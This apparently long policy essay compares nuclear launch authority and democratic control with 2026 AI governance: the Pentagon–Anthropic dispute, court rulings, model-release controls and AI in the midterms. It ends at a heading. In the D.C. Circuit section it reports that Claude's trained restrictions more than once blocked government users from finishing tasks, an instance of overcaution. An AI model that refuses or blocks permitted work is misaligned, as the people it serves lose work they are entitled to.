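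Defenders of the president's sole authority usually argue that a missile can arrive within minutes, which leaves no time for a debate in Congress. Van Buuren replies that this applies only to retaliation. A president considering a first strike would usually have time to consult someone. In 1985, for example, the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union invaded western Europe.

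Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have tried since the Obama administration to pass the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which would prohibit a president from launching a nuclear first strike without authorisation from Congress. They reintroduced it in January 2025, according to the Council for a Livable World, and BillTrack50's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate version as in committee since the day Markey introduced it. Markey also drafted an amendment to that year's defence bill declaring that a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

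Voters seem to agree with Markey. According to a study by the think tank CSIS, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), majorities of the public want Congress and military leaders to have a greater role in authorising nuclear use. Even presidents have disliked parts of the arrangement. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* found that most were horrified when officials showed them the existing plans. Neither the public's views nor the presidents' have changed who decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

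The war with Iran that began in February 2026 made the question urgent. In May, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that President Donald Trump had many of the psychological traits that might lead to an indefensible nuclear attack. In late October, Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) asked organisations to sign an appeal to Congress, citing Trump's threats to use nuclear weapons after the midterm elections. More than 200 groups joined the appeal, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026).

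In June both houses of Congress passed a resolution calling for an end to American involvement in the Iran war. Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) describes the resolution as nonbinding. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) reports that it passed the House by 215 to 208 and the Senate by 50 to 48, and that the fighting continued. On 19 November the Senate rejected another withdrawal resolution by 51 votes to 48, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026). These votes concerned the war as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear use. Still, Congress could not end the war in nine months, so it would have little hope of stopping a nuclear launch, which takes minutes, unless it had changed the rules beforehand.

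### Dahl's argument about guardians

In a 1953 essay, the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler probably ever had (essay excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb*, 2016). He allowed that this might be a temporary adjustment by a healthy democracy, but by 1985, when he published *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he no longer seemed to think so.

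Dahl's book contrasts democracy with guardianship, which is rule by a minority who claim superior knowledge and virtue. Democracies delegate many technical decisions to experts, which is harmless as long as citizens understand enough to set the terms. Dahl thought most citizens did not understand nuclear weapons well enough to do this. They had therefore "alienated" their authority rather than delegated it, giving it away with no clear way to get it back. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival* quotes Dahl's conclusion that the outward forms of democracy can then "clothe a de facto regime of guardianship".

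Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, gives several reasons to doubt that such a dangerous subject needs guardians. Nuclear policy depends on moral questions, such as whether it is right to threaten a massacre in order to prevent one, and weapons experts have no special skill in answering them. Suppose one strategy offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war forever, but nearly every American would die if it failed. Another is more likely to end in war, but the war would kill only a quarter of the population. Technical training can't show which strategy is better.

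The experts also made mistakes on their own subject. The United States put several warheads on each missile, although critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that this would make arms control harder. Both predictions came true, and the Pentagon later proposed going back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the centre that would warn of a missile attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

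Dahl's account fits the planning of nuclear war better than the decision to start one. Specialists chose the targets and wrote the procedures, and few outsiders could check their work. But the politician who gives the order may know very little. According to Dahl, an official who looked after the president's briefcase of launch codes claimed that no president from Johnson to Carter had received an update on its contents. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry therefore calls the arrangement a monarchy. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), Scarry says the country has largely removed its people and its legislature from decisions about defence.

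Politicians have also overruled the experts. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon and others on the Joint Committee wanted it, and Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Elected politicians made that choice, but voters had hardly any part in it.

Public opinion mattered more when people could see the consequences. Alarm about radioactive fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. In a review of Bruce Russett's book *Controlling the Sword*, Warnke reports Russett's finding that the public influences security policy and knows enough to answer the key questions. So if Dahl meant that citizens had lost all control, he overstated the case. They had some control over which weapons the government built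 and tested, though almost none over whether it would use them.

### Four years without a rival

The United States did not use its monopoly on nuclear weapons for conquest. It helped found the United Nations and, in 1946, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, which was less generous than it sounds because the United States would have kept its bombs until a system of inspection was working.

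One explanation, for which there is some evidence, is that democracies do not behave like conquerors. NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper for Truman, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. Truman's own feelings clearly mattered too. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which CrimeReads quotes, Truman said of the bombings that he did not "want to have to do that again, ever". But he did not get this aversion from voters, since 85% of Americans approved of the use of atomic bombs on Japan in a Gallup poll of August 1945.

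A simpler explanation is that the United States had few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. They took a long time to assemble, and bombers would have had to carry them from bases in other countries past Soviet defences. The arsenal was enough to destroy several cities, but probably not to defeat the Soviet Union.

Even with a larger stockpile, America would have needed soldiers to govern the places it threatened, and in the winter of 1945–46 its soldiers wanted to go home. Thousands of them protested in Manila against the slow pace of demobilisation, while their families wrote to Congress. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to roughly 1.5 million by 1947. Voters restrained American power in this case, but their concern was for their sons, not for foreigners.

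The bomb was also a poor means of coercion. While only the United States had it, Soviet-backed communists took control of Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, to which the United States responded by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have made Stalin more cautious, but it did not make him obey Washington. NSC-68 also argued against a surprise attack on the ground that it probably would not make the Soviet leadership surrender.

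These practical limits would probably have prevented world conquest whatever Americans believed, so the monopoly is weak evidence that democratic control acts as a constraint. The Korean War is somewhat better evidence, because the United States had hundreds of bombs by then and accepted a stalemate without using them. But it also had to consider its European allies, who feared Soviet retaliation. No dictatorship has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so there is nothing to compare the American record with.

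### How people without a vote fared

Britain had helped to start the bomb project and expected to remain a partner. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then prohibited the sharing of most nuclear information, even with Britain. The agreement was so secret that Senator McMahon, who wrote the Act, had not known of it. He later told Winston Churchill that he would not have proposed the Act if he had. By 1948 the two governments had declared the agreement void. In 1950 Truman told the British prime minister only that he hoped to keep him informed.

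Britain built and tested its own bomb in 1952. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain's ability to build these weapons alone did more to secure American cooperation than its past contribution had.

The people of the Marshall Islands had no such option. The United States had captured these Pacific atolls from Japan and administered them for the United Nations from 1947. It exploded 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. Before the first test, the navy moved all 167 inhabitants of Bikini to another atoll, where they nearly starved. Some returned in the 1970s, but the government removed them again in 1978 because their food was contaminated. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb called Bravo exploded with two and a half times the expected force and covered the inhabited atoll of Rongelap in fallout. The Americans took about two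 days to evacuate its people.

That April, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. More than 50 of the 67 tests came afterwards. An agreement that took effect in 1986 created a $150 million fund and closed American courts to further claims. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for damaged land, but the fund ran out after paying a small part of that. The United States has given other aid since and maintains that the 1986 settlement was final.

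The right to vote did not protect Americans living downwind of the Nevada test site from radioactive fallout. The government exploded about 100 weapons above ground there between 1951 and 1962 and assured nearby residents that they were safe. Many downwinders later developed cancer, and those who sued ultimately lost on appeal.

The votes of people who lived downwind of the tests helped them more later, when they sought compensation. In 1990 Congress apologised and offered $50,000 to these "downwinders" if they had developed certain cancers. The programme, which also covered uranium miners, paid out more than $2.5 billion before it lapsed in 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it and doubled the payment to downwinders. The revived programme included people in New Mexico, whose families had lived near the first nuclear test and had waited 80 years, but it still excluded the Marshallese.

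The comparison between the Marshallese and the downwinders is imperfect. The $150 million was a large sum for a few thousand people, and the worst-affected Marshallese received far more radiation than most downwinders. The largest explosion above ground in Nevada was about 74 kilotons, while Bravo was about 200 times as large. The islands' remoteness and small population partly explain why they were chosen for such a large test, as does the islanders' lack of a vote. But downwinders had senators who could reopen a bad settlement decades later, while the Marshallese had to negotiate with the government that had harmed them. This counts against the generalisation claim. The best thing voters did for outsiders was the 1963 treaty, and they were also protecting their own children from fallout that crossed borders.

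### What carries over to AI

The history of launch authority applies most directly to AI. One president improvised a rule to address an immediate worry, the rule became permanent before Congress had debated it, and Congress has not managed to change it since. Rules about who commands military AI could become permanent in the same way. Civilian custody is a similar warning, since a safeguard that the president can legally waive may stay in the statute book long after it has stopped working.

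The Joint Committee shows that a legislature can gain real expertise and access to secrets, but also that experts in Congress may become enthusiasts for what they oversee, as McMahon did with the hydrogen bomb.

The monopoly itself is a much poorer guide to AI. A superintelligence might plan, persuade, run factories and operate weapons, so it could help its owner to govern as well as destroy. An official could also use it secretly, whereas nobody can hide a nuclear attack. On the other hand, private companies develop most AI, and it has many civilian uses that ordinary people can judge, while the government owned the bomb programme from the start and kept most of it secret. The bomb also produced little wealth that anyone could share, so its history provides little evidence about whether democratic control of an advanced AI would benefit everyone.

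Nuclear weapons never gave a president much power at home. Nixon still had sole authority to launch them in August 1974, but he resigned because he had lost the support of Congress. He could not have used them to win a vote in the Senate or make civil servants obey him. If an AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs, a president in Nixon's position might have a reason to stay in office.

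## The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. Unlike the atomic bomb, Claude belongs to a private company, so the government has to bargain to use it. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what American institutions do when that bargaining fails. But Claude was not a dominant system, so the government still had ordinary reasons to obey a court.

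### From contract talks to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

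That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all the limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies already buy phone location records and other commercial data without a warrant, and an AI could combine such records into a profile of almost every person in the country.

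In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the administration calls him the secretary of war), told his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from defence work on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

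Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump announced the ban on social media and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth followed with the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a restriction. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

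Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief. The first dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, from 2018, covers much the same danger but from "any person", and legal challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

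The case under the 2010 law went to Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco. On 26 March she suspended the designation under that law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command, and that the measures looked like punishment (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

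The Washington judges were more cautious. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an order of 8 April, they declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered it. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them undecided. They weighed the money one company might lose without a suspension against the harm of having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. They also doubted that the harm to Anthropic was severe, since Amodei had said that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected and had told staff that the company's app had risen to second place in the app store. After the order, the Pentagon and its contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work, but other agencies could use it.

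Lin's final ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, on 27 August, went further than the first. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had said in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic without giving it a chance to respond. She held that the 2010 law was about covert sabotage, so it did not cover a supplier that openly refused a contract term.

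By then the government had also dropped its most alarming technical claim, Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Once the Pentagon installs a model on its own systems, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could try that.

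Anthropic lost one claim. Lin found that it had not shown that a president lacks the authority to order every agency to stop using a company's products. A president with a better motive and more careful lawyers might therefore be able to issue a similar order.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. A disagreement about Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would do what it needed. Katsas rejected the free speech claim on the ground that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what it thought of the company's opinions.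 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest because they involve different laws and penalties. One law covers "any person", a much wider category than "an adversary" in the other. The designation that survived still lets contractors use Claude in work for anyone except the Pentagon. But the judges interpreted some of the same facts differently. Lin also knew about a blocked task, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but treated it as a problem with an ordinary commercial version of Claude that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix. She thought the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, whereas Katsas attributed the penalty to the refused contract term.

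Politics may explain some of this. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

Neither case is over. The government said it would appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. At both sides' request, its earlier appeal against her March order has been on hold until the Washington case ends. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear that case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad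 motive. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Anthropic also has a respectable legal argument. The panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the 2018 law, and Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

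### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Both sides said they were defending democracy. Hegseth said the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

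This argument is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not Amodei. If a company's software ran the country's air defences and its directors opposed a war that Congress had declared, hardly anyone who believes in democracy would want the directors to decide whether the defences worked. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed something uncomfortably close to this, in which the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

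The government also had a reasonable worry about trust. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon cannot fully inspect a model, it depends on the supplier's honesty, which is why Forethought wants outside audits for secret loyalties. But the Pentagon has this problem with every supplier, and excluding a company that states its limits openly does not protect it from one that hides them.

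The phrase "all lawful uses" sounds more democratic than it is. Elected legislators make the laws that set the limits, but the executive's own lawyers usually decide what those laws allow, often in secret, and a court may never consider the question. An AI that refused illegal orders would not have settled the dispute either, because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that might well be legal.

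Anthropic's supporters see a different danger to democracy. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) argues that the company's limits are essential while laws and oversight are inadequate to prevent abuse, and that punishing a company for keeping them sets a dangerous precedent. The group also filed a brief on behalf of dozens of OpenAI and Google researchers, writing in a personal capacity. The researchers agreed that today's best systems cannot safely handle autonomous killing and should not be available for domestic mass surveillance, but left open whether contracts were the right way to prevent these uses. Their support carries some weight because their employers compete with Anthropic for the same contracts.

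The argument about punishment is stronger than the one about Anthropic's limits, and it does not depend on trusting Anthropic. Elections can check a government only if voters know what it is doing. Citizens learned that the Pentagon wanted to remove a ban on mass surveillance from its AI contracts only because the talks leaked and Amodei then publicly explained Anthropic's refusal. If a company can lose its other customers for speaking up, the next company will keep quiet. At a hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

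The strongest parts of both arguments are compatible. The Pentagon can insist on deciding how to use the tools it buys, and a company can refuse to sell on those terms without losing the rest of its business. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin's rulings come close to this compromise. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld partly does too, since it mostly stops the Pentagon from buying Claude directly or through contractors. But it still labels an American company a security risk because of a disagreement over terms. CCIA, a trade group whose members include large technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk.

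The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but thought the company should never have had to make this decision. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) criticizes Congress for failing to pass safeguards against mass surveillance, which leaves Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies". A few powerful people then decide the matter in closed contract talks.

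I think this is the most important criticism of all, because it applies whoever wins in court.

If Congress had prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans with AI, "all lawful uses" would have excluded it, and the two sides would have had no dispute over it. A statute would also have bound OpenAI and every other supplier, whereas Anthropic's contract bound only the users of Claude. The main American rule on autonomous weapons has been a Pentagon directive rather than a statute, so a defence secretary can rewrite it, much as presidents could rewrite the rules on launching nuclear weapons.

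### Control over the release of models

The dispute over military use concerned what one customer could do with Claude, but in June 2026 the government also began to influence which models anyone could use. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

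The government's actions that summer made companies' cooperation look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that, whatever the order calls it, the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

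There is a good case for some kind of licensing. A model that can find weaknesses in banks' software could do a lot of damage before anyone outside the company had examined it. Governments already license medicines for similar reasons. But Congress wrote the standard that a new medicine must meet, and a manufacturer whose medicine fails can ask for reasons and go to court. A developer under the 2026 framework has no comparable statute to rely on. It also has a strong incentive to take part, even though participation is officially voluntary, because it has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market.

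Courts are poorly placed to supervise export-control decisions. The export-control law of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, although a company can still claim that a decision violates the Constitution. Courts can also be too slow. In the supply-chain case, Lin took 17 days to grant an injunction and delayed its effect by another seven. At that pace, a lawsuit filed on 12 June would have brought relief after 24 days, five days after the models were back.

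The framework is even harder to judge because the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without knowing the tests, voters cannot tell whether officials are holding back a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike its developer. The second is a fair worry, though not proven, because a judge has found that the government retaliated against Anthropic. But by June the government was also working with Anthropic on cyber defence, using a new model called Mythos, which suggests that its attitude to the company was more mixed than Trump's post implied.

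### What each institution limited

The executive moved fastest by far, cutting Anthropic off from much of the government within hours with two social media posts. Officials at the Treasury, the State Department and elsewhere complied almost at once. The executive's internal safeguards did little to slow it. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the negotiations, but Michael wrote it instead. However, the executive respected the courts in one important way. Lin's March order largely restored Anthropic's position outside the Pentagon, and the executive appealed against it without asking for an emergency suspension.

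Congress limited the government mainly through a law it had passed 16 years earlier, which required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any, and Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more information. More than 30 former defence officials and technology policy experts had urged Congress to investigate, according to Protect Democracy. The missing explanation eventually helped Anthropic in court, so the requirement was useful even though the committees did not enforce it.

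The courts used the First and Fifth Amendments and the 2010 law to stop the broadest penalties 27 days after Trump's announcement, soon enough to save most of Anthropic's business. The company had said it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026. The courts were much slower and more deferential about the Pentagon itself. The exclusion under the 2018 law was in force for almost seven months before the D.C. Circuit ruled on it, and the Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed about three weeks before the ruling. No court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because nobody had asked one to. The rulings protect a company that refuses to help with these uses, but the government can still pursue them with another company's model.

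Press coverage had mixed effects. The public learned about the negotiations from reports in January and February, but those reports also angered the Pentagon, and the supply-chain threat came only after the dispute had become public. Journalists also published material unflattering to Anthropic, including a memo in The Information in which Amodei told staff that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said was "just straight up lies". The D.C. Circuit cited the memo as a sign that the relationship had broken down. Voters and judges got much of what they knew about the dispute from the press, though it could not reverse any decision.

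Anthropic's limits were the only ones in this dispute that applied directly to surveillance and weapons, but they were fragile. They existed only in a contract, and the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor technically enforce the terms, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. Its only real power was to stop selling, which mattered less once the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth made this point to Amodei when they met.

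Even if Anthropic had won every point, foreigners would have gained little privacy, because the company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. The limit on autonomous weapons would have helped people abroad more, since they are the most likely targets. But Anthropic's main argument for that limit was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which could change as the models improve.

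## The 2026 US midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and Democrats won control of Congress. Anger about AI data centres helped them, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). AI had never been so prominent in a national election, so the election is the best test yet of whether voters can steer AI policy. It can't show what would happen if a ruler who controlled a dominant AI system ignored an election result.

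### What candidates offered and what voters wanted

Candidates mostly talked about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for the state to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost about $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, wanted to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown unseated a Republican senator he had called "the face of data centers".

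A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed building data centres in their area, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which over 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. These polls are a poor guide to how many votes the issue changed, because people can worry about AI and still vote on prices or the war with Iran.

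Local ballot measures are better evidence, because each one concerned only data centres. Voters in ten states decided 41 of them and went against data centres in 40 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory, but the public directly controlled a small part of AI policy where the vote was binding.

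Votes on data centres gave the public control over only a small part of AI development. A town can keep out a data centre, but the developer may build it in the next county, and the ban does not affect how the company trains its models or who can use them. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build AGI at all, and that nobody has ever voted on this. Lovely is sure that the public would say no. The data centre votes make that plausible, but voters who object to noise and higher electricity bills might still want what AI produces.

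Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, he is the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. When he announced the bill, he had one cosponsor and had not yet released the full text, so voters had little to judge. A separate bill would give the public a share in the AI companies.

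### What the AI industry's money bought

AI companies' executives and investors funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Most of its money comes from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

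The two networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get a nominee who shared its views. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

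After June the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

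The results don't clearly show that voters punished the AI industry, because candidates on the other side of the debate lost too. Public First spent about $860,000 on a Republican in Florida and $960,000 on another in Alabama, and both were defeated. Most Republicans with support from either network lost, and a good year for Democrats is enough to explain much of that. The writer Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) also shows that most of the money spent on losing sides came from crypto groups, which spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Brown in Ohio.

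The networks' decision to hold back spending is more revealing than their losses. By late October, Leading the Future's network had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centre boom. If he is right, public opinion limited the industry's influence before anyone voted by making an AI group's endorsement a liability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

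It is less certain what the winners can now do. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Senator Markey's prediction that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". The election changed who oversees the executive branch's AI policy, and Congress can investigate and refuse funding. But Trump still runs that policy and can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

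### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns also spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads.

That total includes harmless uses, such as an artificial handshake in place of stock footage, as well as ads that attribute invented words to an opponent. An ad from Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, showed a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. Talarico still won, but we can't tell from one race how many votes the ad changed.

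By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads, and only 27% carried a disclaimer about their use of AI, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The true share may be lower. The researchers found ads partly by searching for these disclaimers, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), so they were more likely to miss ads that looked real and had no disclaimer.

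Thirty states require some kind of AI disclaimer, but these rules are only useful if someone enforces them in time. In New York, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, ran an ad showing AI-generated versions of the governor and New York City's mayor strolling through a park and making themselves look bad. The ad never mentioned AI, although state law required it to. Democrats complained to the Board of Elections in August, as Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*. A ruling after election day could punish the campaign, but voters would already have seen the ad.

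In a survey by a foundation linked to the political consultants' trade association, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to fabricate a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such fakes may influence even voters who recognise them as AI, and that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything. If voters dismiss true reports as fakes, elections become a weaker check on those in power.

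Fake videos may not be the most effective use of AI in a campaign. In April, a Republican operative expected AI agents to call voters and try to persuade them, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). The evidence about such conversations is much better than the evidence about the ads.

### What the persuasion experiments found

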